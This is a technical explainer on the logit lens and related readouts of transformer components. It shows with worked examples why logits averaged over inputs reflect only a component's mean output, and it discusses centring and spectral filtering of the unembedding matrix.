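# The logit lens and basis-based readouts of transformer components

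## What the logit lens reads from a component

The logit lens is a technique for interpreting the intermediate vectors of transformer language models, the type of neural network behind GPT-2 and most chatbots since. Given a text, such a model scores every token (a word or a fragment of a word) that could come next. To produce these scores, it first computes a series of vectors, long lists of numbers that people can't interpret directly. The logit lens multiplies one of these vectors by the matrix that produces the model's final scores, then lists the tokens with the highest results.

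Researchers often want a list of token scores that describes one part of the model, such as a single attention head, across thousands of inputs. Averaging the scores over the inputs takes the least computation. A basis-based readout instead looks for several token vectors that together account for what the head produces. The two methods can describe the same head quite differently because of how a transformer assembles its predictions.

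### The residual stream

A transformer replaces each token of its input with a vector of fixed length $d$ and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block (or MLP), which works on each position separately. Neither block overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes a vector of its own and adds it on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the total at a given position is

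$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_c h^{(c)},$$

where $x_0$ is the vector of the input token and $h^{(c)}$ is the output of component $c$. This is an exact identity.

An attention block contains several heads that run side by side, and the component of interest is usually one of them. Ordinary code hides the individual head, because it stacks the heads' results and multiplies the whole stack by one large output matrix. But as Elhage and colleagues point out, one can cut that matrix into blocks, one per head, multiply each head's result by its own block and add up the products, and the answer is the same. Each product is the output of one head. The computation for a head at position $t$ has three steps:

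1. Multiply the vector $x_s$ at every position $s$ up to $t$ by a matrix $W_V$.
2. Mix the results, using attention weights $a_{ts}$ that are positive and sum to one.
3. Multiply the mixture by the head's own block $W_O$.

The head's output at position $t$ is $h_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} a_{ts} W_V x_s$. The matrices $W_O$ and $W_V$ stay fixed after training, but the attention weights $a_{ts}$ and the vectors $x_s$ depend on the text, so the vector the head adds depends on the input. The sum $\sum_{s \le t} a_{ts} W_V x_s$ often has only 64 or 128 entries, which confines all of the head's outputs to a subspace of at most that many dimensions, while the residual stream can have thousands.

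### From the stream to token scores

Two operations turn the final state into a prediction. The first is a normalisation. In its older form, LayerNorm, it subtracts from the entries of the vector their average, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned offset. Newer models such as Llama 2 use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The second operation is the unembedding, a matrix $U$ with one row per token. The score, or logit, of token $j$ is the inner product of its row $u_j$ with the normalised state:

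$$\ell_j = u_j \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(x_{\text{final}}).$$

A softmax converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a logit is meaningful only relative to the logits of other tokens.

The division inside the normalisation is the one step that spoils the additive picture, since the divisor depends on the whole stream. On any given input, though, it is a single number $\sigma$. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the usual remedy, which is to treat $\sigma$ as a constant and absorb the remaining parts of the normalisation into the matrix that follows. With $U$ adjusted in this way, the logit splits into one share per component:

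$$\ell_j = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(u_j \cdot x_0 + \sum_c u_j \cdot h^{(c)}\Big) + b_j,$$

where $b_j$ is a constant for each token. Some authors go further. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, leave the normalisation out of their equations altogether to keep the sum in view.

### The lens and its 2020 origin

The logit lens applies these last two operations early, to a state $h$ from somewhere in the middle of the model:

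$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h) = U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h).$$

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) derives the logit lens formula by writing the final state as the intermediate state $h$ plus the updates of all later layers, then setting those updates to zero. This gives the prediction the model would make if it skipped those layers.

The idea comes from *interpreting GPT*, a blog post by the pseudonymous nostalgebraist (2020). The post applies the lens to GPT-2, mainly the version with 48 layers, 1,600-dimensional vectors and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. In the earliest layers, the top tokens were sometimes nonsense. Later layers gave shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and then better ones, which were often close to the final prediction well before the last layer. For example, after "model with 175", the top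 token was "million" at one stage and later a comma, while the text continued with "billion".

The logit lens is not mathematically guaranteed to work. As the post notes, one could build a model that computes exactly what GPT-2 computes but rotates its vectors at every layer, and the lens would then return gibberish. The post suggests that the lens works because residual connections make it easy for training to keep the same coordinate system across layers, while weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones.

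The post also warns that the lens shows "some of what is going on, not all of it". In one of its examples, GPT-2 received a text that used the word "plasma" and then repeated the same phrase up to the point where "plasma" should come again. The model correctly predicted "plasma", but the lens ranked it low at that position until the very last layers. The model's internal states must have kept some information about "plasma" for it to copy the word, but the lens's top-ranked tokens at that position didn't reveal it before those layers.

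Belrose and colleagues later found that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT 125M. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token was often the input token. They also measured a systematic bias towards certain tokens. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average distribution differed from the model's average output by about 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ). For comparison, the corresponding gap between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B is 0.0068 bits.

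One of their explanations is that if later layers add something that is far from zero on average, the model may come to depend on it as a constant, which the lens leaves out. Their replacement, the tuned lens, therefore learns an offset for each layer and a matrix that converts the layer's coordinates into the final layer's. Recent users of the plain lens tend to make weaker claims based on it. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, uses it only on the last ten layers and treats its readings as a sign that information is decodable, without calling them direct causal evidence.

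### One component, many inputs

Everything so far concerns the whole residual stream at one layer and position. Because the final logit is a sum, one can also apply the unembedding to a single term and compute $u_j \cdot h^{(c)}$, the amount component $c$ adds to token $j$'s logit on this input. This is usually called direct logit attribution. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) presents it as an extension of the logit lens to individual components.

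It is hard to tell what a head does in general from a single input, so the next step is to collect its outputs over a dataset. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) run trivia questions through the language model Mistral-7B, average a head's outputs over the tokens of each prompt, and stack the resulting vectors into a matrix with one row per question. They then have to choose one list of tokens to represent all the rows, a problem that doesn't arise with a single vector.

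Published formulas for the logit lens differ in whether they include normalisation. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of character counting, normalises every state first, while *LLM Microscope* (2025) uses plain $Uh$. For one vector, the normalising divisor doesn't change the ranking, because it divides every score by the same positive number. But over a dataset, it affects how much each input counts. Rescaling every output to the same length gives inputs on which the head added almost nothing as much weight as inputs on which it added a great deal.

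All of these scores measure only the direct path from a component to the logits. Later layers also read what the component added, and they may amplify, transform or cancel it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons cancel earlier output by adding the negative of what is already in the stream. They also found that the unembedding mostly interacts with a fairly small fraction of the stream's dimensions. A head could use the remaining dimensions to pass information to a later layer without giving any token a high score. The lens has similar limits when applied to the full stream. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) warn in *PatchLens* that a top-ranked token may not survive the later layers. Information that the model does use later may also not appear near the top of the ranking.

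The technical note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that although the stream is a sum of contributions, changing one contribution also changes all the later ones in non-linear ways. On that view, the architecture doesn't guarantee that the logit lens is valid, so its validity has to be shown empirically. This seems right, because the shares $u_j \cdot h^{(c)}$ correctly account for a computation that has already happened but don't predict the effect of removing the head. Ferrando and colleagues mention a further complication, self-repair, in which downstream components partly compensate for an intervention. The direct reading is therefore likely to be most informative for heads near the end of the model, where few layers remain to act on their output.

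### Mean and spread

Let $h_1, \dots, h_n$ be the outputs of one component on $n$ inputs, and let them be the rows of a matrix $H$. Their average is $\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i$, and its direction is the mean direction of the component. Each output is then the mean plus a deviation,

$$h_i = \mu + \delta_i,$$

and the deviations sum to zero. Centring means subtracting $\mu$ from every row, so that only the $\delta_i$ remain. The average squared length of the outputs, or energy, splits the same way:

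$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|h_i\|^2 = \|\mu\|^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|\delta_i\|^2.$$

The cross terms $2\mu\cdot\delta_i$ sum to zero because the deviations $\delta_i$ sum to zero. The last term is the total variance, which measures how far the outputs typically lie from their average.

Suppose a component produces four two-dimensional outputs, (7, 3), (3, −1), (5.5, 0.5) and (4.5, 1.5). Their mean is (5, 1). Their deviations from the mean are (2, 2), (−2, −2), (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), so they vary mostly along the diagonal from lower left to upper right. The squared length of the mean is 26 and the total variance is 4.25, which gives an energy of 30.25.

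The variance of the cloud along a unit vector $v$ is the average of $(v \cdot \delta_i)^2$. It is 4 along the rising diagonal and 0.25 along the falling diagonal. No direction has greater variance than the rising diagonal, so it is the first principal component of the data. The second principal component is the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to the first, and in higher dimensions each later component is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The fraction of the variance that a set of directions explains is the share of the deviations' total squared length that those directions can reproduce, so the first principal component here explains 4/4.25, or about 94 per cent.

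The mean in this example points almost horizontally, and the cloud runs diagonally. In general, the mean doesn't determine the principal components, because moving the whole cloud changes its mean but leaves its principal components the same. Principal components also have no labels, since they are just the directions in which the data vary most. Each row of $U$ is labelled with a token, but it need not lie along a principal component. Basis-based methods such as SOMP and TextSpan build their descriptions from labelled directions like these.

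The spread matters more for some heads than for others. Chughtai and colleagues studied how the language model Pythia-2.8b recalls facts, using 106 prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". A head's output is a weighted sum over earlier positions, so they could trace its contribution to the correct answer back to particular words. For a given relation, they call a head a subject head if the words naming the subject supply, on average, more than ten times as much of that contribution as the words stating the relation. They call it a relation head if the words stating the relation supply more than ten times as much as the words naming the subject.

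Relation heads for "has the capital city of" raise the logits of many cities at once, and of nearly the same cities whichever country the prompt names. On those prompts the outputs are close to $\mu$ and a single list of cities describes the head well, although preliminary results suggest that the outputs depend more on the subject in larger models. The outputs of subject heads vary more with the subject. Some of these heads raise the logit of "basketball" even when the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from, and a head that raises the logits of sports for athletes does not do so for Stephen Hawking. Averaging over such subjects blends outputs that have little in common, and most of what distinguishes them is in the $\delta_i$.

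Which kind of behaviour a head shows can depend on the dataset. In the study, head 31 in layer 13 matters both for prompts about sports and for prompts about countries. Its outputs may barely change within either group but differ a good deal between the two. It is not obvious which tokens should describe such a component.

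## Why averaged logits follow the mean direction

The simplest way to get one list of tokens for a component is to score every token against every output and average the scores. The result depends on the outputs only through their mean. To see this, write each output as $h_i = \mu + \delta_i$. The logit that output $i$ gives to token $j$ is then

$$u_j \cdot h_i = u_j \cdot \mu + u_j \cdot \delta_i.$$

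The term $u_j \cdot \mu$ is the same for every input, so averaging leaves it alone. The other term averages to $u_j \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \delta_i$, which is zero because the deviations sum to zero. Therefore

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_j \cdot h_i = u_j \cdot \mu.$$

Averaging the logits over ten thousand inputs gives exactly the same logits as applying the unembedding once to the mean output. Variation around the mean does not affect these averages, so doubling every deviation, flipping its sign or setting it to zero would leave each token's average logit unchanged.

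The four outputs from earlier, (7, 3), (3, −1), (5.5, 0.5) and (4.5, 1.5), have the mean (5, 1). Suppose one token's vector is (1, 0) and a second token's is $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, the direction that explains 94 per cent of the variance. The first token gets logits of 7, 3, 5.5 and 4.5, with an average of 5. The second gets 7.07, 1.41, 4.24 and 4.24, with an average of 4.24, so it ranks below the first. The averages would be the same if all four outputs were (5, 1).

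Small changes to the procedure don't help much. If each output is first divided by its own normalising factor $\sigma_i$, the averaged scores follow $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i/\sigma_i$, which is a weighted mean but still a single vector. The scores can also be averaged over a group of tokens. Basile and colleagues do this when they use the logit lens as a baseline for finding heads that deal with countries, scoring each head by the mean logit of country-related tokens. That score equals $\bar{u}_C \cdot \mu$, where $\bar{u}_C$ is the average unembedding vector of those tokens. A head that writes "France" for one question and "Japan" for the next therefore gets the same score as a head that adds the same weak mixture of countries every time, if their mean outputs are equal.

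### Long token vectors

An inner product is the product of two lengths and a cosine:

$$u_j \cdot \mu = \|u_j\| \, \|\mu\| \cos\theta_j,$$

where $\theta_j$ is the angle between token $j$'s vector and the mean. The length of $\mu$ is the same for all tokens, so the ranking depends only on $\|u_j\|\cos\theta_j$. A token with a vector of length 2 and a cosine of 0.3 scores $0.6\,\|\mu\|$. It beats a token with a vector of length 1 and a cosine of 0.5, even though the latter points closer to the mean. Because $\|\mu\|$ has no effect on the ranking, even a head whose outputs nearly cancel on average gets a full list, and nothing in the order of the tokens reveals how weak the mean was.

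This matters because token vectors differ in length. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) compared these lengths in GPT-2 small with $u_j \cdot \beta$, where $\beta$ is the offset in the final LayerNorm. This term measures how readily the model generates token $j$, because it is added to the token's logit whatever the input is. Longer vectors tended to have more negative values of $u_j \cdot \beta$, which makes their tokens less probable. Many of the longest vectors belong to rare tokens, including "glitch tokens" such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", which occur so rarely that their vectors are poorly trained. Some glitch tokens have short vectors, however.

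There is independent evidence that $u_j \cdot \beta$ tracks word frequency. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) reports a rank correlation of 0.78 between this quantity and a word's frequency in the training corpus of GPT-2 small. Removing $\beta$ made the model's average predictions much flatter, and their KL divergence from the corpus frequencies rose from 0.14 to 0.83. In the two largest GPT-2 models it rose only to 0.17, so the link between this offset and frequency may be specific to small models.

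The token vectors of GPT-2 small share a common direction, and their average cosine similarity with their own mean $\bar{u}$ is 0.518. This shared part makes the vectors longer, but it adds the same amount, $\bar{u} \cdot \mu$, to every token's score, so it can't change the ranking. The relevant length is therefore that of $u_j - \bar{u}$. Yamagiwa and colleagues repeated the comparison after subtracting $\bar{u}$ and found the same trend, with a slightly weaker correlation.

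They also checked whether long token vectors have long components in the subspace that a head can write to, since only that component of $u_j$ can contribute to the inner product with the head's output. Using the heads' output weights after the final normalisation, they found an average rank correlation of 0.67 between a token vector's full length and the length of this component, or 0.55 after subtracting $\bar{u}$. A rare token can therefore get a high average score from a modest cosine. If its cosine were negative, its length would instead push it towards the bottom of the list, which people usually don't read.

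The offset $\beta$ can also enter a head's list directly. Applying the complete final LayerNorm to each head output before unembedding adds the same term, $u_j \cdot \beta$, to every head's averages. In GPT-2 small, this term favours frequent tokens. Leaving $\beta$ out of the calculation avoids the problem.

### Cancellation, offsets and dilution

Token length affects which tokens the mean favours. A head can also write a token strongly on some inputs without the mean reflecting it, because opposite deviations cancel, a constant offset dominates the scores, or the head spreads its output over many tokens.

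Cancellation is the most extreme case. Suppose a head adds 3 times the unit vector of "he" on half the inputs and subtracts the same amount on the other half. The logit of "he" is then 3 or −3 and averages 0, which is also the average for a token that the head never affects. Averaging the squares of the logits would avoid this, since

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (u_j \cdot h_i)^2 = (u_j \cdot \mu)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (u_j \cdot \delta_i)^2,$$

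which is 9 for "he". The last term is the variation that the plain average leaves out.

A constant offset is a vector that the head adds on every input. If it is large, $\mu$ is close to it, and the list can consist of whichever tokens align with it, even if the offset doesn't represent any token. But even a large offset barely changes the ranking if it is almost perpendicular to the differences between token vectors, because it then adds nearly the same amount to every score.

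Dilution requires neither opposite signs nor a large offset. Imagine a head that writes the names of months. There are $K$ tokens with perpendicular unit vectors $e_1, \dots, e_K$, and the head writes each of them equally often with strength $s$. It also always adds an amount $c$ of a comma, whose unit vector $e_0$ is perpendicular to the others. If $k(i)$ is the month on input $i$, then

$$h_i = s\,e_{k(i)} + c\,e_0, \qquad \mu = \frac{s}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e_k + c\,e_0.$$

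When the head writes "April", the logit of "April" is $s$, the comma's logit is $c$, and the other months' logits are 0. Each month is correct for only one in $K$ inputs, so its mean logit is $s/K$, while the comma's mean logit is still $c$. The comma therefore ranks first in the averaged list when $c > s/K$. With $K = 12$ and $s = 6$, the threshold is 0.5, so the comma ranks first at $c = 0.6$, even though the correct month's logit is ten times as large on every input.

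This alone has little effect on a top-ten list, because the comma takes only one place and the twelve months follow with 0.5 each. The months drop out of the list only if the constant part of the output raises at least ten other tokens above 0.5. That is quite possible in a real vocabulary, because the token vectors can't all be perpendicular. GPT-2 small, for example, has 50,257 tokens and only 768 dimensions. If the other token vectors had unit length and pointed in random directions, about ten of them would score above 0.5 by chance once $c$ reached 3.5. The month would still be well ahead on each input, with a logit of 6. Real token vectors aren't random, so this is only a rough guide to the size of the effect.

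The assumption that the months are perpendicular is probably too pessimistic. Related tokens tend to have similar vectors, and then each month also gets some credit when the head writes another one. If every pair of months has cosine similarity $\rho$, the mean logit of a month is

$$\frac{s}{K}\big(1 + (K-1)\rho\big).$$

With $\rho = 0.3$, each name's mean logit is 2.15 instead of 0.5, and for very large $K$ it approaches $s\rho$ rather than zero. This may be why averaged lists often have a recognisable theme. But the same overlap can promote a token on the same topic that the head never writes. If "month" has a cosine of 0.4 with each of the twelve names, its mean logit is 2.4 and it ranks above all of them.

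If the months aren't equally common, the share of inputs on which the head writes the token replaces $1/K$. For example, a token that the head writes with strength 6 on one input in a hundred has a mean logit of 0.06.

Averages work well when a head has few alternatives and a small offset. With two tokens and $s = 6$, each has a mean logit of 3, so a constant token needs $c$ above 3 to beat them. With one token, the mean logit stays at 6. Dilution depends on how many different outputs a head has, not on how many tokens it promotes, so averages also work well for the capital-city relation heads that Chughtai and colleagues found.

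### Counting the top tokens

An alternative is to list the top tokens for each input separately and count how often each token appears. If only the top token is kept, the months in the example above have the highest counts as long as $c$ is below 6, whereas averaging requires $c$ to be below 0.5. Counting also helps with cancellation, since "he" can be the top token on the inputs where the head adds it.

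But the result depends on how many tokens one keeps. With the top two, the comma appears on every input, in second place, and each month appears on a twelfth of them. The comma then wins the count again, and this happens even when $c$ is too small for it to win the average:

| Constant $c$ | Highest mean logit | Most often first | Most often in the top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | months | months | comma |
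| 0.6 | comma | months | comma |
| 7 | comma | comma | comma |

Here $K = 12$ and $s = 6$. When the constant is larger than anything the head writes in response to the input, counting doesn't help, because the comma ranks first every time. Looking at single inputs removes the dilution but leaves $\mu$ in every vector.

### How large the mean is

The share of a head's energy that lies in its mean shows how much of the output an averaged list could describe at best. For the month head, the energy splits into the squared length of the mean and the total variance as follows:

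$$s^2 + c^2 = \Big(\frac{s^2}{K} + c^2\Big) + s^2\Big(1 - \frac{1}{K}\Big).$$

With $K = 12$, $s = 6$ and $c = 0.6$, the energy is 36.36, of which 3.36 comes from the mean and 33 from the variance. An averaged list therefore reflects only 9 per cent of this head's energy, and the comma at the top of the list accounts for 1 per cent of the total.

The squared length of the mean also equals the average inner product over all pairs of outputs:

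$$\|\mu\|^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i\sum_k h_i \cdot h_k.$$

If all the outputs have the same length, the mean's share of the energy equals their average cosine similarity, so outputs that point in similar directions have a large mean.

In the small language model GPT-Neo 125M, for example, the input embeddings have an average length of about 11.4, and their mean vector has a length of 11. Since $11^2/11.4^2 \approx 0.93$, the mean accounts for about 93 per cent of the energy, or slightly less if the lengths vary a lot. The average cosine similarity between two embeddings is also about 0.93, as expected, and falls to 0.0024 after subtracting the mean.

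An offset of this size can make a readout useless. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo each use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. Unembedding a token's input vector nearly always returns that token in GPT-2, but in an informal test on GPT-Neo, it returned the token with the longest vector regardless of the input. The shared offset contributed so much to every score that the differences between inputs no longer affected which token scored highest.

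These are embeddings, however, and attention heads may behave differently. *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (Yamagiwa and Shimodaira, 2024) provides slightly more relevant evidence. It applies the same energy split to the hidden states of six small models, two each from the BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 families, using about 12 million vectors from a corpus of books. The mean's share of the energy generally increased with depth. In GPT-2, the variance also grew, but the squared length of the mean grew faster.

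The mean's share of the energy also depends on the inputs being averaged. In the sixth layer of BERT base, the vectors for "once" and "winked" have nearly the same energy, 494.1 and 485.6, but the mean accounts for 49 per cent of it for "once" and 83 per cent for "winked". Averaging over many different words adds the differences between words to the variance. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira therefore split the total variance into the spread within each word's vectors and the spread between the words' means. The same split applies to prompts. When Basile and colleagues average a head's outputs over the tokens of each prompt, they remove the variation within prompts before either the logit lens or a basis-based method is applied.

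In GPT-2, the mean of a hidden state is the sum of the mean outputs of all the components so far, plus the mean of the input vectors. So if the hidden state's mean is large, some of these means must be large too. But a few components could supply most of it, so the typical attention head's mean output need not be large.

### Evidence from attention heads

The evidence on heads themselves is less direct. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) use a finer average than $\mu$, estimating a head's average output separately for each token it operates on. They treat the rest as context-specific computation. They used these averages to predict how the average vector of each token type changes from layer to layer in GPT-2, Gemma-2 and Qwen-3-14B. They also tried replacing each head's attention pattern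 with a single average pattern for all tokens, which makes the head add the same vector to every token type. This made the predictions worse, increasingly so in deeper layers.

A single vector per head is therefore not enough even to predict averages. But this test doesn't show how large that vector is. Because representations tend to point in similar directions, Adler and colleagues subtract the overall mean before they measure accuracy, so a constant vector adds little to their score.

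Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured how many directions attention outputs occupy. They found an effective dimensionality of about 60 per cent of the full space, compared with about 90 per cent for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Even 60 per cent of hundreds or thousands of dimensions is a lot to summarise with one direction. But effective dimensionality is again a measure of spread and doesn't give the length of the mean.

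Another way to compare the mean with the variation is ablation, which replaces a head's output and measures what changes. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out, setting an output to zero removes both $\mu$ and $\delta_i$, while setting it to the mean removes only $\delta_i$. If setting it to the mean barely changes the model's behaviour, the variation may not matter much for that behaviour.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) contains a result of this kind for induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence that has occurred before. In GPT-2 small, replacing the top induction head's output with its mean lowered the activation of one later neuron only from about 9 to about 8. A different ablation of the same head, based on the beginning-of-sequence token, lowered it to about 4. Most of the head's effect on this neuron therefore came from its mean output. However,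 the mean was taken over only the second half of each sequence, where the repetition occurs, so it carried information about the repetition that a mean over ordinary text might lack.

Some heads' outputs stay close to their mean across inputs. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) replaced the outputs of first-layer heads with their means over 1,000 samples, and the model's mean squared error was only 0.0002. The paper concludes that these heads' outputs hardly depend on the input and that the heads may act as a bias term. Their direct contributions to the model's output were also close to zero. In a language model, a token list would describe such a head's output accurately but explain little about its purpose, since any effect would have to act through later layers.

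Results like these don't replace a direct measurement of $\|\mu\|^2$ relative to the energy, which is easy to make. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira give an algorithm that keeps only a running mean vector and a running average of the squared lengths, without storing the individual outputs. It would make sense to report this share next to any averaged token list. A low share means the list leaves out most of what the head writes. A high share is harder to interpret, because the constant part may not be the interesting part. If the month head had $c = 20$, its mean would hold 92 per cent of its energy, and the averaged list would correctly rank the comma first, even though the head would write the comma on every input and only the months would depend on the text.

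## Removing the common direction while keeping a single ranking

An averaged token list reflects the component's mean output. Like the logit lens, the simplest fixes turn one vector into one ranked list, but they correct the vector first. One can subtract a mean from it, delete certain directions of the unembedding, or fit a map that takes it from the component's layer to the end of the model.

### Subtracting a mean

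Subtracting $\mu$ from a single output leaves its deviation, and the score of token $j$ becomes

$$u_j \cdot (h_i - \mu) = u_j \cdot h_i - u_j \cdot \mu.$$

The centred score is a token's logit on one input minus its average logit over the dataset, so the list now starts with the tokens that the component promotes more than usual. For the month head, with twelve months, a strength of 6 and a constant comma of 20, the comma comes first on every input before centring. After centring, when the head writes "April", "April" scores 5.5, the comma 0 and every other month −0.5.

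But this doesn't produce a list for the whole dataset. The deviations sum to zero, so the average centred score of every token is zero. To get one list for many inputs, one has to subtract a mean from somewhere else, usually a broader sample of text:

$$\text{score}_j = u_j \cdot (\mu - \mu_{\text{ref}}).$$

Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, use such a difference to steer models, which means adding a vector to the residual stream while the model runs. They write each state of the stream on a target dataset, such as a set of fantasy stories, as

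$$x_i = \alpha_i f + b + v_i,$$

where $f$ is the direction that represents what the stories have in common, $b$ is an offset present in all of the model's states, and $v_i$ is noise that averages out. The mean over the stories is then close to $\alpha f + b$, with $\alpha$ the average of the $\alpha_i$. The mean over ordinary training text is close to $b$, and subtracting it leaves $\alpha f$.

At layer 29 of GPT-2 XL, the raw means for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories all had the same top five tokens: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After the subtraction, the fantasy list began with "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical", and the science fiction list with "humankind", "humanity" and "mankind". Centring also improved steering. On six tasks, such as naming a country's capital, vectors added at layer 15 of GPT-J reached 45.7 per cent accuracy with centring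 and 29.2 per cent without. Most of this gain came from two tasks, and centring didn't help at every layer. How far off-centre a layer's states were didn't seem to predict whether centring would help there.

The idea comes from older work on word vectors, in which each word has one fixed vector in every context. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) found that such vectors share a nonzero mean, whose length is roughly a sixth to a half of the vectors' average length. In the five English sets they describe, the mean accounts for at most 29 per cent of the energy, compared with about 93 per cent for GPT-Neo's input embeddings. They subtract the mean and then remove the first few principal components, about one for every hundred dimensions. The first two components visibly tracked word frequency in a plot.

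With both steps, the similarity between two word vectors matched human judgements better in 13 of 14 comparisons, usually by less than five points. Performance on word analogies improved by only 0.4 per cent. Mu and Viswanath suggest this is because solving an analogy involves subtracting one vector from another, which already cancels part of what they share. A similar cancellation limits what we can infer from their result about token lists, because whatever all the rows of $U$ share has no effect on the ranking. Only removing the mean of the component's outputs, or the frequency directions, can change the ranking.

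### When the mean is the content

Subtracting the mean makes sense only if the shared part is a nuisance, but the shared part may be exactly what the component contributes. Suppose a head adds 4 times the unit vector of "the" on every input. Its output is constant, so every centred output is the zero vector, and no readout of the centred outputs can show "the". Yet removing the head divides the odds of "the" by $e^4$, or about 55, on every input, provided that the head affects no other token, the normalising divisor is 1, and later layers don't compensate.

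The offset $\beta$ in GPT-2 small's final LayerNorm is a real constant of this kind. It helps the model's average predictions match word frequencies, and an analysis that centred everything would miss the offset.

Whether $\mu$ is content or a nuisance depends on the question. It is content if one wants to know what the model would lose without the component, how much the component adds in total to a token's logit, or why the model favours some tokens regardless of the text. It is a nuisance if one wants to know how the component responds to its input, because $\mu$ is the same for every input. It was also a nuisance for Jorgensen and colleagues, who wanted to know what distinguishes fantasy from other text. The state they steer already contains the offset $b$, so adding $\mu_{\text{target}}$ would add $b$ a second time.

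The choice of reference matters just as much. For the capital-city relation heads, subtracting the mean over prompts about capitals would remove the cities, which are the most informative part of these heads' output. Subtracting the mean over general text would probably keep the cities and remove only what the heads also write elsewhere. Both choices are valid, but the first describes differences between countries and the second describes what is special about capital-city prompts.

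A centred list therefore can't replace a list for $\mu$. It seems better to report both, along with the mean's share of the energy, than to assume in advance that one is noise. Centring also affects which tokens a basis-based method selects.

### Filtering the spectrum of the unembedding

Mean subtraction requires a dataset. Spectral filtering requires only the unembedding matrix, which it splits by singular value decomposition:

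$$U = Q \Lambda V^\top.$$

The columns $v_1, \dots, v_d$ of $V$, called the right singular vectors, are perpendicular unit vectors in the residual stream. The matrix $\Lambda$ contains the singular values $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$, and $\lambda_i = \|U v_i\|$ is the length of the vector of logits that $v_i$ produces. A direction with a large singular value thus has a large effect on the logits for its length. Removing the $k$ leading directions from a vector $h$ takes four steps:

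1. Decompose $U$, after absorbing the learned weights of the final normalisation into it.
2. Take the $k$ right singular vectors with the largest singular values.
3. Subtract the part of $h$ that lies along each of them, which gives $P_k h = h - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (v_i \cdot h)\, v_i$.
4. Multiply the result by $U$ and rank the tokens as usual.

Cancedda (2024) introduced filters of this type in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*. In Llama 2, he found one very large singular value, followed by a long tail that drops only at the end. A token's projection on the first direction closely reflects how frequent the token is. The direction is worth removing because this projection differs between tokens and therefore affects their ranking.

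Cancedda mostly removed directions at the other end of the spectrum. He divided the directions into 20 bands and called the last one, with the smallest singular values, the "dark" subspace. A vector in this subspace barely changes the logits, so the logit lens is likely to miss it. But when he filtered the output of the fourth MLP in Llama 2 13B, the model's loss stayed high until he put the dark band back.

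The reason was the first position in the text, which always holds the same beginning-of-sequence token. The MLP writes a long and almost entirely dark vector there. Heads with no useful function in a given context can then direct their attention to this position, called an attention sink. To check this, Cancedda swapped the filtered parts of the states between texts instead of deleting them. The swap scrambled every position except the first, whose state is the same in all texts, and the sharp dependence on the dark band disappeared. Filtering only the first position brought it back. A constant is again essential to the model, but here neither a centred list nor an ordinary one would reveal it. With the dark band left in place, removing a quarter of the directions after layer 12 raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74.

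Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, filter text embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole texts for search and clustering. To find the directions that favour common tokens, they construct an "average token", a vector whose logits approximate the logarithms of the token frequencies in a corpus. They then remove one singular direction at a time from this vector and measure how much the logits of the 100 most frequent tokens change. The changes were largest for directions at both ends of the singular value spectrum, so their filter keeps only the directions in the middle.

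They tried the filtering on a passage about the logit lens. With Mistral-7B, the top six tokens before filtering were a comma, "the", "in", "a", an opening bracket and "and". After filtering, they were "hidden", "activation", "hidden", "Hidden", "lens" and "activ". The filtered vectors also did better on a benchmark of 49 tasks. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, keeping the middle half of the directions raised the average score from 50.07 to 54.57 with one standard prompt.

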